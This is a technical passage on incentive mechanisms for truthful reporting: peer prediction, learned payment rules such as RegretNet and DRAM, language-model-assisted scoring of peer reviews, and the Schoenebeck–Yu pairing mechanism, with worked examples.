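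The computed table can reward lying if the beliefs used to compute it are wrong. A diner who thinks her peer will say "high" with probability $q$ expects $2q$ from saying "high" and $3(1-q)$ from saying "low", and the two are equal at $q=0.6$. If the operator assumes that diners with low impressions hold $q=0.4$, but their actual $q$ is above 0.6, they expect to earn more by lying. In the first town, where a low impression implied $q=0.6$, they would be indifferent.

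The constraints also cover only the case where one diner deviates while the other stays honest. If both always say "low", each earns 3, nearly twice the honest average. An extra constraint can't remove this problem, because with two reporters, two signals and one task, some uninformative equilibrium always pays more than honesty. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, treat collusion separately from the basic program. Kong and colleagues allow more reporters and optimise a different quantity, honesty's lead over the other equilibria. They describe any table for two answers by four numbers, including the break-even belief (0.6 here), and choose the numbers that make this lead as large as possible.

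### Estimating the beliefs while paying for reports

An operator who doesn't know the beliefs could estimate them from past reports, but only if those reports were honest, which depends on the payments at the time. A bad payment table gives people a reason to lie, and their false reports distort the next estimate. By contrast, the seller in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, can experiment safely with the reserve price because honest bidding remains optimal even if that price is badly set.

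*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) gets around this with safety margins, which are extra payments that protect against a wrong estimate. In its example, two workers label images as "cat" or "tiger". Both kinds of image are equally common, each worker is right 90 per cent of the time, and looking at an image takes effort equivalent to a payment of 0.1. The program allows fines, and its cheapest solution pays 5/32 for agreement and charges 5/32 for disagreement. On average, a worker who looks then earns exactly 0.1 and one who guesses earns nothing. If the workers are right only 80 per cent of the time, looking earns them 0.056, which doesn't cover the effort. Paying and charging 1 instead of 5/32 would cover it for any shared accuracy above about 66 per cent.

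The margin needed to protect a payment table against estimation error depends on the size of the error and the size of the payments. Let $\kappa$ be the largest payment or fine in the table, and let $\eta$ be the largest error in the operator's estimated probability of any set of peer reports. Such an error changes an expected payment by at most $2\eta\kappa$, so a table that satisfies every constraint with a margin of $\delta\ge2\eta\kappa$ under the estimate also satisfies the original constraints under the true probabilities. But a larger margin needs larger payments, which also increase $\kappa$, so no margin protects against a very bad estimate.

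Han and colleagues therefore begin with some verified answers. Their algorithm, DRAM, works as follows.

1. For an initial batch of tasks, the operator buys the correct answer from an expert and pays workers for matching it.
2. From all reports so far, the operator estimates how each worker's signal predicts a peer's report, along with a bound on the error.
3. The operator solves the linear program with a margin large enough to cover that error.
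4. The resulting table stays in force until the number of completed tasks has doubled. The operator then returns to step 2 with more data and a smaller margin.

With $N$ workers and $T$ tasks, honesty is every worker's best response to honest peers throughout, with a probability the operator can set as close to 1 as desired. The total paid beyond the workers' costs grows like $N\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. (Han and colleagues call this total "regret", which has a different meaning in the rest of this section.) The square root arises because the error after $t$ tasks is about $1/\sqrt t$ and the insurance costs a proportional amount per task, which adds up to order $\sqrt T$ over all tasks. No reliably truthful rule can do better in the worst case, because some pairs of priors are almost impossible to distinguish using data but require incompatible payments. The method learns only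 the beliefs. The proof uses the constraints of the linear program and a statistical bound on the estimation error.

The guarantee assumes that workers care only about the current payment. A worker who plans ahead might misreport now to shift the later tables in her favour. The guarantee also doesn't cover equilibria in which everybody lies. The operator needs to know something about the prior, such as how rare the rarest answer is, to work out how long the first phase must last.

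In their simulations, Han and colleagues calculated these inputs from the true distribution. Three workers with accuracies of 68, 70 and 72 per cent labelled a million tasks with three possible labels. Across 1,000 runs, every table made honesty more profitable than lying or guessing, by at least 0.074. But the first phase took roughly 100,000 tasks, and each expert answer cost 3, ten times the cost of a worker's effort on one image. Verification alone therefore cost about a third of the minimum the workers could have been paid over the whole run.

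*Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016), an earlier adaptive scheme, addresses the narrower problem of finding the reward level that best trades effort against cost. The operator searches for this level with a bandit algorithm, which balances trying new options against repeating good ones.

### Training a network with a regret penalty

A linear program needs a variable for every possible payment and a constraint for every possible lie. If two reporters each give ten yes-or-no answers and the payment depends on both full sets of answers, each person has 1,024 possible reports, so the program has just over a million variables and about as many constraints. Written reports have far too many possible values for this approach.

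Auction researchers faced the same obstacle earlier. Myerson derived the revenue-maximising auction for a single item in 1981, but theorists know very little about the best auction for several items. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to find good ones. Their method, RegretNet, uses one network to allocate the items based on the bids and another to set the prices. The networks' design prevents them from selling an item twice or charging a bidder more than her stated value for what she receives. It doesn't ensure that honest bidding is optimal, so training uses a penalty to encourage this.

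The penalty uses regret, the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting. If bidder $i$ has true values $v_i$, the others bid $v_{-i}$, and $u_i$ is her value for what she receives minus the price, her regret is

$$\max_{v_i'}\,u_i(v_i',v_{-i})-u_i(v_i,v_{-i}).$$

An auction is truthful if regret is zero for every possible set of values. RegretNet minimises the sum of negative revenue, a multiple of the regret and a multiple of its square. The weight on a bidder's regret rises as long as that regret persists.

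Carried over to peer prediction, the procedure would be:

1. Choose a prior and draw signals from it for a group of simulated reporters.
2. Feed their reports to a network that outputs a payment for each.
3. With the network held fixed, search for the misreport that would earn each reporter the most while the others stay honest.
4. Adjust the network to lower the expected cost plus a penalty on the gains found in step 3.
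5. Increase the penalty where gains remain, draw new signals and repeat.

*Auction learning as a two-player game* (2020) lists RegretNet's training loop in much this order. For step 3, RegretNet uses gradient ascent, which starts from some bid and repeatedly moves it in the direction that most increases the bidder's gain. *ProportionNet* (2020), which adds a fairness requirement to RegretNet, takes 25 of these gradient steps per update during training and 1,000 in the final test.

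The auctions trained by Dütting and colleagues had very low measured regret and closely resembled the optimal auctions where these were known. But regret is the maximum gain from misreporting, and an incomplete search can miss the most profitable misreport. Any error from the search therefore underestimates regret and makes the rule look more truthful than it is.

For example, the forecaster from the first section believes in rain with probability 0.7. If we add to the quadratic rule a bonus of 0.2 for announcing exactly 1, she gains $0.2-0.3^2=0.11$ in expected score by announcing 1 instead of 0.7. A gradient search that starts from her honest announcement finds that the expected score is flat there, stops, and returns a regret of zero. A trained network can contain a similar bonus that nobody intended, because training removes only the gains that the search finds. An and Du (2026) warn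 in *Methods and Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that mechanisms which look truthful in training can fail against a stronger search. Longer searches from several starting points help, but they take considerably more computing time and still test only the kinds of misreport included in the search.

Average regret can also hide large gains from misreporting. An average of 0.001 may mean that everyone can gain 0.001, or that one reporter in a thousand can gain 1. Curry, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Mechanism Design* that large violations may affect so few bidders that standard tests miss them, and that even a small possible gain may change bids by a lot. Certification would replace the search for profitable misreports with a proof that none exist, as in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026), where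 verifying a set of ten trained auctions took between 21 and 100 minutes.

### Why reports are harder than bids

RegretNet can require honesty to be optimal whatever the others bid because a bidder's values affect how much she likes the result of an auction. Someone paid for a report, by contrast, cares only about the payment. If she knew her peer would report "low", she would choose whichever report pays most against "low", whatever her own signal. Zero regret for every possible peer report would therefore require a payment that doesn't depend on her own report.

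Training has to use *interim* regret instead, which averages over what the peer might say:

$$\max_r\sum_t\Pr(t\mid s)\,\big[\pi(r,t)-\pi(s,t)\big].$$

*A Survey of Online Auction Mechanism Design Using Deep Learning Approaches* (2021) describes Feng and colleagues' extension of RegretNet, which does this for auctions. For reports, every constraint depends on the prior because the average is taken over it. A network trained on reporters simulated from one prior can therefore be truthful for that prior but fail for another, like the table that paid 2 and 3.

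Minimizing payments causes another difficulty, because the network can reach zero cost and zero regret by paying nobody. A network trained to maximize auction revenue doesn't have this problem, since it scores badly if it does nothing. To rule out paying nobody, the penalty has to require a margin, as the linear program does. The network is then penalized whenever truthful reporting doesn't earn at least a set amount more than the best lie.

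Measuring regret also doesn't reveal the uninformative equilibria. Under the table that pays 2 and 3, an honest diner has zero regret, yet both diners can still earn 3 by always saying "low". To catch this, a designer could let the simulated reporters choose their own strategies and see which ones they adopt. But according to *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022), no-regret learning alone doesn't guarantee that reporters will converge to honest reporting. Reporters who learn this way earn about as much in the long run as the best fixed strategy would have earned them.

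*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) takes a more ambitious approach and computes an equilibrium at every training step. One network designs the payoffs of a game, and a second, trained beforehand, predicts how the players will behave. The first network then learns from the predicted outcome. A game may have many correlated equilibria (equilibria in which a coordinator may advise the players), so the second network always predicts the one with the highest entropy, roughly the one in which play is most spread out. Small changes in the payoffs then normally lead to small changes in predicted behaviour, which training requires.

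The method improved results on contracts, job scheduling across machines and the design of games with a given equilibrium. But the gains shrank when Thoma and colleagues replaced the predicted equilibrium with one from an exact solver. For contracts, the employer's average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05 under one definition of equilibrium and from 0.33 to 0.20 under a looser one. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the designing network exploited errors in the predicting network. An incomplete search for misreports has the same weakness. In peer prediction, choosing one equilibrium would also leave the central problem unsolved, because the reporters might settle on a different one that pays them more.

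A search found no published example of a neural payment rule trained in any of these ways for peer prediction without reference answers, though it could easily have missed a paper. The survey by Curry and colleagues lists applications beyond auctions in matching, facility location, data markets, market making, contracts and persuasion, but not in peer prediction.

### Rules that are proper by construction

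Training needs no penalty if every rule the network can represent is already truthful. Dütting and colleagues designed RochetNet this way for auctions with a single bidder. Its adjustable parameters define a menu of bundles and prices, and the bidder can also take nothing and pay nothing. She states her values and receives the option that is best for her according to those values, so lying never gets her a better option than telling the truth, whatever the menu contains.

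The same idea produces scoring rules. Each menu item is a pair of payments, one for rain and one for a dry day. The forecaster announces a probability and receives the pair with the highest expected payment at that probability. Her expected payment, as a function of her belief, is the maximum of several straight lines and is therefore convex. By the theorem of Gneiting and Raftery, the rule is proper whatever menu training produces. With a finite menu, the rule is proper but not strictly proper, like the zero-one score.

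The table from the linear program is a menu of this kind with two items. Saying "high" pays 2 if the peer also says "high", saying "low" pays 3 if the peer also says "low", and both pay 0 if the reports differ. The two items have equal expected payments when the probability that the peer says "high" is 0.6.

In auctions with several bidders, two bidders may choose the same item if each has a separate menu. GemNet, which Curry and colleagues describe as the state of the art, trains a menu for each bidder and then adjusts the prices with an integer program until no conflict remains. Payments for reports involve no scarce item, so this adjustment would be unnecessary unless the reporters shared a fixed budget.

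### Fitting a proper rule to human grades

When a reference answer is available, optimisation within the class of proper scoring rules already works on real data. In two undergraduate algorithms courses, students wrote reviews of one another's homework, and an instructor reviewed the same submissions. Having a language model grade the students' reviews by comparing them with the instructor's would be easy but not proper, and students may raise their expected score by making up comments. ElicitationGPT (Wu and Hartline, 2024), as described in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), uses the model only to read the reviews and calculates the scores with a formula.

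The model condenses the instructor's reviews of an assignment into a list of points, such as "the base case is correct". For each point, it decides whether the writer of a given review agrees, disagrees or doesn't mention it. The prior for a point is the share of submissions for which the instructor agrees with it. A student's agreement counts as a forecast of 1, disagreement as 0, and not mentioning the point as a forecast equal to the prior. A proper scoring rule then compares the student's forecast with the instructor's verdict.

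One of the rules that Wu and Hartline tested is V-shaped, after the graph of its expected score. If the instructor finds the base case correct in a fifth of submissions, it gives these scores:

| Student's review | Instructor agrees | Instructor disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 1 | 0.375 |
| Disagrees | 0 | 0.625 |
| Says nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't checked the base case expects 0.5 whether she guesses or stays silent. A student who has checked it and is right averages 0.7.

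The scores remain proper even if the model sometimes misreads a student's review, as long as it reverses her meaning no more than half the time. However it misreads the review, a student with no information can't expect to score higher than she would by saying nothing. Both results assume that the model reads the instructor's reviews correctly. They also assume that, on each point, a student either knows the answer or knows nothing beyond the prior, which fits what Lu and colleagues saw in the reviews.

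ElicitationGPT's scores agreed poorly with the instructor's grades for the reviews. The average of the V-shaped scores had a correlation of only 0.294 with them. Lu and colleagues therefore choose the six numbers in the table for each point to minimize the squared error between the total score and the instructor's grade. They require that a student who knows the answer does best by stating it and that one who doesn't know does best by saying nothing. These conditions are linear and the error is convex, so gradient descent can find the best fit. The resulting rule, called the Aligned Scoring Rule, reached a correlation of 0.717 with the instructor's grades. Its mean squared error was 1.73 on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.74 for giving every review the same grade.

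The data covered 516 reviews of 22 assignments, about 23 per assignment. With six parameters to fit for every point on an assignment's list, the rule could overfit such a small sample, so the correlation is convincing only to the extent that it holds for reviews not used in the fit. The fitted parameters do look sensible in the assignment that Lu and colleagues show, where a student's remarks on clarity hardly affected her score, while remarks on the correctness of the algorithm affected it strongly.

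Here the scores are learned, and the proof that the rule is proper depends on the linear conditions and on assumptions about how the model reads text. A poor fit would produce grades that the instructor disagrees with, but the rule would still be proper.

### What is lost without a reference answer

Suppose another student's review replaces the instructor's as the reference. A student who has found an error in the base case can be fairly sure what a careful instructor would write, but much less sure what a classmate will write, since the classmate may have missed the error or not mentioned it. Her belief about the reference is somewhere between the prior and certainty, and the operator doesn't know where, so the linear conditions of Lu and colleagues no longer describe her choice. The operator could ask for her exact belief, but most peer-prediction mechanisms collect only signals, so the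 operator has to know which beliefs go with each signal.

Frongillo and Witkowski showed in 2017 exactly how much the operator has to know, and *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* restates their result. With two possible answers, a belief is a number between 0 and 1, and any payment table that rewards honesty divides that range at a threshold. The table that pays 2 and 3 has its threshold at 0.6, so it rewards honesty for every prior that puts the belief after a high signal above 0.6 and the belief after a low signal below it. The operator therefore needs to know a threshold that separates the two beliefs, but not their exact values.

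With three answers, a belief is a point in a triangle. Each report has a row of payments, and its expected payment is a linear function of the belief. The beliefs for which one report pays best form a region with straight edges, and together these regions make up a *power diagram*. Each region has a centre $v$ and a weight $w$, and a belief $u$ belongs to the region for which $\lVert u-v\rVert^2-w$ is smallest. The expanded square contains the same term $\lVert u\rVert^2$ for every region, so this amounts to comparing linear functions of $u$, just as with expected payments. For a single task and a given set of possible priors, a truthful payment rule exists exactly when some power diagram places all the beliefs that can follow each signal inside that signal's region.

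A designer can use this to tell when training cannot work. Suppose the operator pays for reports on several restaurants with one table. At the first, the beliefs after a high and a low signal are 0.8 and 0.4, and at a more popular one they are 0.9 and 0.7. A cut at 0.75 works for both, and paying 1 for matching on "high" and 3 for matching on "low" produces it. A third restaurant has a bad reputation, with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.1, and needs a cut between those two numbers, so no single table works for all three. Neither does any network whose only inputs are the two reports. A network that also received information about the restaurant, such as its past ratings, could choose a different cut for each. Truthful reporting would then depend on how often the network put the cut between a restaurant's two beliefs.

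Even with a perfect cut, students can agree on what to write, and a proper rule will pay them well for predicting it. A payment based on a single pair of reports can't distinguish such an agreement from two honest reviews that happen to match. Scoring against the instructor's review avoids this problem because students can't change what the instructor writes.

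## Learning the scoring function from the reports themselves

With many similar tasks, the operator can estimate from the reports what each signal implies about a peer's signal, but reporters who know this may lie to shape the payment rule in their favour. Han and colleagues needed some verified answers to solve this problem. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, which Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu released in 2020 and published in 2021, solves it with a suitable payment formula. Whatever scoring function is learned from the reports, nobody can expect to earn more than honest reporters would under the best scoring function. This *pairing mechanism* learns the scoring function, but the proof depends on the hand-derived payment formula that uses it.

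### Telling matched reports from mismatched ones

Suppose Ann and Ben grade the same batch of conference papers. If the operator picks one paper and looks up both grades, the pair $(x,y)$ comes from the joint distribution $P(x,y)$. If the operator takes Ann's grade for one paper and Ben's for another, the pair comes from $P(x)P(y)$, because the papers are independent. The ratio

$$r(x,y)=\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

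is above 1 for grades that go together more often than they would by chance. Correlated Agreement uses only the fact that a ratio is above 1, while the pairing mechanism can also use its size.

To turn the ratios into one number, the designer chooses a convex function $\Phi$ with $\Phi(1)=0$ and averages it over mismatched pairs:

$$D_\Phi=\sum_{x,y}P(x)P(y)\,\Phi\big(r(x,y)\big).$$

This number is the *Φ-divergence* between the joint distribution and the independent one. It is a mutual information in the broad sense used earlier, so garbling never raises it. Choosing $\Phi(a)=a\ln a$ gives Shannon mutual information, and $\Phi(a)=a^2-1$ gives the chi-squared divergence.

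Schoenebeck and Yu write the divergence as the highest value that any scoring function can reach. The argument relies on the same fact as proper scoring rules, that a convex function lies on or above its tangents. The tangent to $\Phi$ with slope $b$ has height $ab-\Phi^*(b)$ at the point $a$, where

$$\Phi^*(b)=\max_a\,[\,ab-\Phi(a)\,]$$

is the *convex conjugate* of $\Phi$. Therefore $ab-\Phi^*(b)\le\Phi(a)$ for all $a$ and $b$, with equality when $b=\Phi'(a)$.

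Now take any scoring function $K$, set $a=r(x,y)$ and $b=K(x,y)$, and average over mismatched pairs. Because $P(x)P(y)\,r(x,y)=P(x,y)$, the result is

$$\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,K(x,y)-\sum_{x,y}P(x)P(y)\,\Phi^*\big(K(x,y)\big)\;\le\;D_\Phi.$$

The two sides are equal when $K(x,y)=\Phi'(r(x,y))$ for every pair. This choice of $K$ is the *ideal scoring function*, written $K^*$. It is a function of the ratio, so an operator who knows the prior can calculate it directly. We can also think of $K$ as a detector of whether two grades belong to the same paper, and of $K^*$ as the best such detector.

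### The pairing payment

The left side of the inequality is an average over matched pairs minus an average over mismatched pairs. The operator can therefore pay Ann using one pair of each kind. He chooses a bonus task $b$ and two different penalty tasks, $p$ for Ann and $q$ for Ben, and pays her

$$K(x_b,y_b)-\Phi^*\big(K(x_p,y_q)\big).$$

Ben's payment has the same form. As in the Dasgupta–Ghosh mechanism, neither reporter must know in advance which tasks will be used for the bonus and which for the penalty. The proof concerns only averages, so the bonus task can also serve as one of the penalty tasks, and two tasks are enough.

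The only structural change from Dasgupta–Ghosh and Correlated Agreement is that the penalty score goes through $\Phi^*$. This matters because, as Shnayder and colleagues showed, for some priors no scoring function makes honesty strictly best if the operator adds and subtracts the same function. With the ideal scoring function and a suitable $\Phi$, the pairing payment is strongly truthful for every stochastically relevant prior with finitely many signals.

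### Three grades for a paper

In the paper's example, reviewers can choose "reject", "neutral" or "accept". Half of the submissions are good. Reviewers give a good one these three grades with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and a bad one with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Given the quality of the paper, their grades are independent. The joint probabilities and the ratios, with the grades in the order above, are

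$$P=\frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix}5&2&3\\2&1&2\\3&2&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad r=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&1&0.75\\1&1&1\\0.75&1&1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

A reviewer who would reject a paper expects the other reviewer to reject it with probability 0.5. This probability is 0.4 for a reviewer with a neutral impression and 0.3 for one with a favourable impression. The three signals lead to different beliefs, so stochastic relevance holds. But the determinant of $P$ is zero, so the determinant mechanism would pay honest reviewers nothing on average.

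With the chi-squared divergence, $\Phi'(a)=2a$ and $\Phi^*(b)=b^2/4+1$ for the non-negative scores used here. The ideal score is therefore twice the ratio, and the amount subtracted is the squared ratio plus 1.

| Ratio of the pair | Score if it is the bonus pair | Amount subtracted if it is the penalty pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (same grade, "reject" or "accept") | 2.5 | 2.5625 |
| 1 (at least one "neutral") | 2 | 2 |
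| 0.75 (one "reject", one "accept") | 1.5 | 1.5625 |

If both reviewers are honest, the bonus pair scores 2.5 with probability 0.40, 2 with probability 0.36 and 1.5 with probability 0.24, for an average of 2.08. The penalty pair falls in the three rows with probabilities 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32, so the operator subtracts 2.04 on average. Each honest reviewer therefore earns 0.04 on average, which is exactly the chi-squared divergence.

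Now suppose Ben is honest and Ann isn't. If she always says "neutral", she scores 2 and loses 2 every time, so she earns nothing. If she always says "reject", she averages 2 on the bonus task and loses 2.05 on the penalty, for a net loss of 0.05. If she swaps "reject" and "accept", the penalty is still 2.04, but the bonus average falls to 1.92, for a net loss of 0.12.

With these figures, a reviewer who would reject the paper expects a score of 0.05 for saying so, 0 for "neutral" and −0.15 for "accept". A reviewer with a neutral impression expects 0 for reporting it and −0.05 for either of the other grades, so both reviewers do best by reporting honestly.

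Different choices of $\Phi$ give different payments for the same reviewers.

| Divergence | $\Phi(a)$ | Ideal score at ratio $r$ | Amount subtracted at ratio $r$ | Average honest payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | $a^2-1$ | $2r$ | $r^2+1$ | 0.04 |
| Shannon (Kullback–Leibler) | $a\ln a$ | $1+\ln r$ | $r$ | 0.02 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert a-1\rvert$ | ½ if $r>1$, −½ if $r<1$ | the same score | 0.08 |

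The last row is Correlated Agreement, with every score lowered by one half. Its scores depend only on whether the ratio is above or below 1, which is why it can leave ties. Ann loses nothing under Correlated Agreement if she reports her neutral opinions as "reject", but under the chi-squared payment this lowers her average from 0.04 to 0.03. For strong truthfulness in general, Schoenebeck and Yu require $\Phi$ to be differentiable and both $\Phi$ and its conjugate to be strictly convex. Two signals could then lead to the same report without any loss only if their ratios agreed for every report by the peer, which stochastic relevance rules out.

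Individual payments vary widely around these averages. With three separate tasks, an honest reviewer's chi-squared payment ranges from −1.06 to 0.94 and is negative 48 per cent of the time. Its standard deviation is 0.56, fourteen times its average. The operator can reduce this variation by averaging the payment over many choices of bonus and penalty tasks.

### Why a wrong scoring function only lowers pay

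Without knowing the prior, the operator has to learn the scoring function:

1. Divide the tasks into learning tasks and at least two scoring tasks.
2. Fit a scoring function to the reports on the learning tasks.
3. Apply the pairing payment, with that function, to the reports on the scoring tasks.

Ann might lie on the learning tasks to get a more favourable function. Whatever function $K$ results, it doesn't depend on the scoring tasks, so the inequality above applies to the reports on those tasks and limits her average payment to the divergence between matched and mismatched *reports*. Garbling never increases a divergence, so this limit is no higher than the divergence of the honest signals. In the example, no lie on either set of tasks can raise her average payment above 0.04. Schoenebeck and Yu conclude that reporters have reason to help the operator find the ideal function, because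 a worse one only lowers what they can earn.

For the chi-squared payment, one can write down exactly how much an error costs honest reporters. It is

$$\frac14\sum_{x,y}P(x)P(y)\,\big(K(x,y)-K^*(x,y)\big)^2.$$

Suppose the operator scores two rejections at 3 instead of 2.5. The average bonus rises by 0.10, but the average penalty rises by 0.11, so honest reviewers earn 0.03. If he scores two rejections at 2, the bonus falls by 0.10 and the penalty by only 0.09, and they again earn 0.03. For other choices of $\Phi$, the error has a different formula but is also never negative.

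The next table compares two cases. In the first, the operator uses the scoring function that is ideal for honest reviewers. In the second, he refits the function to the reports he receives, with an unlimited number of tasks to learn from.

| Strategy | Function fixed at $K^*$ | Function refitted to the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Ann always says "neutral" | 0 | 0 |
| Ann always says "reject" | −0.05 | 0 |
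| Ann reports "neutral" opinions as "reject" | 0.03 | 0.033 |
| Both report "neutral" opinions as "reject" | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| Ann alone swaps "reject" and "accept" | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Both swap "reject" and "accept" | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Refitting gives each strategy the highest score its reports can earn, which is never more than 0.04. But if Ann swaps the grades throughout, a refitted function treats her "reject" as "accept", so the swap no longer lowers her score. Schoenebeck and Yu's definition of strong truthfulness allows for this by exempting all relabellings, including those where only one reporter swaps the names.

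A reporter who ignores her signal cannot earn a positive expected payment, however badly the scoring function is fitted. Matched and mismatched reports then have the same distribution, so her expected payment is an average of terms $K-\Phi^*(K)$. Setting $a=1$ in the tangent inequality shows that each term is at most $\Phi(1)=0$.

The reduction theorem combines these limits. Suppose a learning algorithm, given honest reports on $m$ learning tasks, finds a function within $\epsilon$ of the ideal payment with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then the pairing mechanism with $m+2$ tasks is approximately truthful with the same error and probability. Stochastic relevance makes the mechanism approximately informed truthful, and the conditions on $\Phi$ make it approximately strongly truthful when there are finitely many signals. The algorithm has to work well only on honest reports, because even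 complete failure on dishonest ones only lowers the liars' pay.

Which lies the theorem rules out depends on the size of the error $\epsilon$. The error has to be below 0.04 for honest reviewers to earn more than lazy ones. But Ann can earn up to 0.033 by reporting neutral opinions as "reject", so the error has to be below 0.007 to guarantee that honesty earns more than this strategy. With a fixed number of tasks, the error can't be zero for every prior, because no payment formula has these divergences as its exact average.

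### Why not pay the estimated divergence directly

An operator could use the reports to estimate the divergence and pay that amount without a scoring function, as in Kong and Schoenebeck's original mutual information mechanism. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* notes that such estimates are biased and that this kind of mechanism is truthful only as the number of tasks approaches infinity. The bias can also favour dishonest reporters.

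Suppose two drivers are paid to report their commuting times on 100 days, and each day both make up a random number with many decimal places. No number occurs twice, so in the operator's table of frequencies, each number from one driver is paired with exactly one number from the other. The reports look perfectly dependent, with an estimated chi-squared divergence of 99, although they are independent.

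The pairing mechanism avoids this mistake by applying the function to days it didn't use for fitting. The new random numbers don't appear in the table, so the simplest version of the learning algorithm gives them a score of 0, and each driver's payment is $0-\Phi^*(0)=-1$. Schoenebeck and Yu stress that their limit on payments for dishonest reports holds even for strategies that make learning impossible. But honest drivers who report to several decimal places would also receive −1 with such a table, so continuous reports need a different way to fit the function.

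### Two ways to fit the function

In the *generative* approach, the operator estimates the prior and calculates the scoring function from it. When there are only a few possible grades, he counts how often each pair of grades occurs on the learning tasks, divides that frequency by the product of the two grades' separate frequencies, and applies $\Phi'$ to the estimated ratio.

Schoenebeck and Yu prove a bound for this method when every pair of signals that can occur has a probability above some number $2\alpha$. Let $c$ be the largest slope of $\Phi$ between $\alpha$ and $1/\alpha$. If the estimated probabilities differ from the true ones by less than $\alpha$ in total, the payment error is at most $6c/\alpha^2$ times that difference. With $n$ possible signals, the number of learning tasks needed is then at most proportional to

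$$\frac{c^2}{\alpha^4\epsilon^2}\,\max\{n^2,\ln(1/\delta)\}.$$

This proves that a finite number of tasks is enough, but it is a poor guide to the actual number. For the three-grade example, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.02 and $c$ is about 100, so the factor $c^2/\alpha^4$ alone is about $6\times10^{10}$. A first-order calculation from the formula for the chi-squared error gives an average loss of about $4/m$ with $m$ learning tasks, which implies that far fewer tasks are needed. With 400 learning tasks, honest reviewers would earn about 0.03 instead of 0.04.

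With 100 learning tasks, the expected loss would be about 0.04, which is all an honest reviewer could have earned. A reviewer who always says "neutral" gets exactly zero in this version, because every estimated ratio is then 1. Below about 100 tasks, a lazy reviewer would therefore earn at least as much on average as an honest one, even though nobody can be overpaid on average. Even with more tasks, an honest reviewer sometimes loses money, while the lazy reviewer is certain to get zero. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* uses constant answers to show that honesty isn't best for everyone under the pairing mechanism, since some people also care about risk.

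The *discriminative* approach doesn't estimate the prior. The operator chooses a class of possible scoring functions and looks for the one that would have paid the most on the learning tasks:

1. Divide the learning tasks into three equal groups.
2. Take both reporters' answers from the first group as matched pairs.
3. Combine Ann's answers from the second group with Ben's from the third as mismatched pairs.
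4. Choose the function $K$ with the highest average of $K$ on the matched pairs minus the average of $\Phi^*(K)$ on the mismatched pairs.

Because of the inequality, maximising what the reporters earn is a way to estimate the ideal function. If the class of functions is convex, this is a convex optimisation problem that standard methods can solve.

This approach can handle commuting times. Suppose each day's expected travel time has a normal distribution and each driver's actual time differs from it by independent normal noise. Measure both times in standard deviations from the mean, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. With Shannon's measure, the ideal scoring function is

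$$K^*(x,y)=1-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)+\frac{2\rho xy-\rho^2(x^2+y^2)}{2(1-\rho^2)}.$$

The 2020 version of the paper prints a ratio that leaves out part of each driver's own distribution, which changes the coefficients but keeps the function quadratic. The operator can therefore search among quadratic functions, which have only a few coefficients to fit. Under a quadratic function, a made-up number with many decimal places gains nothing from being unique.

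Schoenebeck and Yu prove that a number of tasks proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ is enough if the class contains the ideal function and isn't too complex. They measure complexity by the number of pairs of upper and lower bounding functions needed to enclose every function in the class to a given accuracy. Quadratic functions with bounded coefficients satisfy this condition. The number of possible signals doesn't appear in the bound, so there can be infinitely many signals. However, the theorem for continuous signals gives only approximate informed truthfulness, because the proof of strong truthfulness requires finitely many signals.

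If the true relationship between the drivers' times isn't quadratic, the bound no longer applies. The operator would still never overpay on average, but more learning tasks would not remove all of the loss for honest drivers.

### From a classifier to a payment

The simplest way to extend the payment beyond two reviewers is to pair Ann with a random peer. Schoenebeck and Yu point out that the number of learning tasks doesn't grow with the number of reviewers, as long as every pair of reviewers is sufficiently related. In an earlier extension of Correlated Agreement, by Agarwal and colleagues, the bound on the number of learning tasks grows in proportion to the number of reviewers. But random pairing discards most of the information, and Schoenebeck and Yu call it "clearly wasteful and not useful in practice" in the published version. If only Ann and Ben out of 100 reviewers read the papers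 and the other 98 answer at random, Ann has one chance in 99 of being paired with Ben, and her average payment falls from 0.04 to 0.0004.

The alternative is to combine the other reviewers' grades into one large report. Adding a reviewer then never lowers the divergence, even if that reviewer answers at random. In the three-grade example, Ann's ideal average payment rises from 0.04 with one honest peer to 0.067 with two and 0.089 with three.

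A table of frequencies can't take advantage of this for long. With ten other reviewers, there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ possible combinations of their grades, and most of them will never occur in the learning tasks. Schoenebeck and Yu avoid the table by writing the ratio in a different way:

$$r(x_i,x_{-i})=\frac{P(x_i\mid x_{-i})}{P(x_i)},$$

where $x_i$ is Ann's grade and $x_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's. The denominator is how often Ann gives that grade, which is easy to count. The numerator is the probability of her grade given all the others, which is what a probabilistic classifier estimates. Any method that predicts one person's answers from other people's can therefore supply the scoring function.

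The operator trains the classifier on the learning tasks and uses it on the scoring tasks. Suppose two other reviewers have rejected the bonus paper and the classifier gives a probability of 0.56 that Ann will reject it. She rejects 40 per cent of papers overall, so the ratio of the forecast to her overall rate is 1.4 and, under the chi-squared payment, she scores 2.8 if she says "reject". For the penalty, the operator calculates the same kind of ratio from her grade for one paper and the classifier's forecast for a different one, squares it, adds 1, and subtracts the result from her score.

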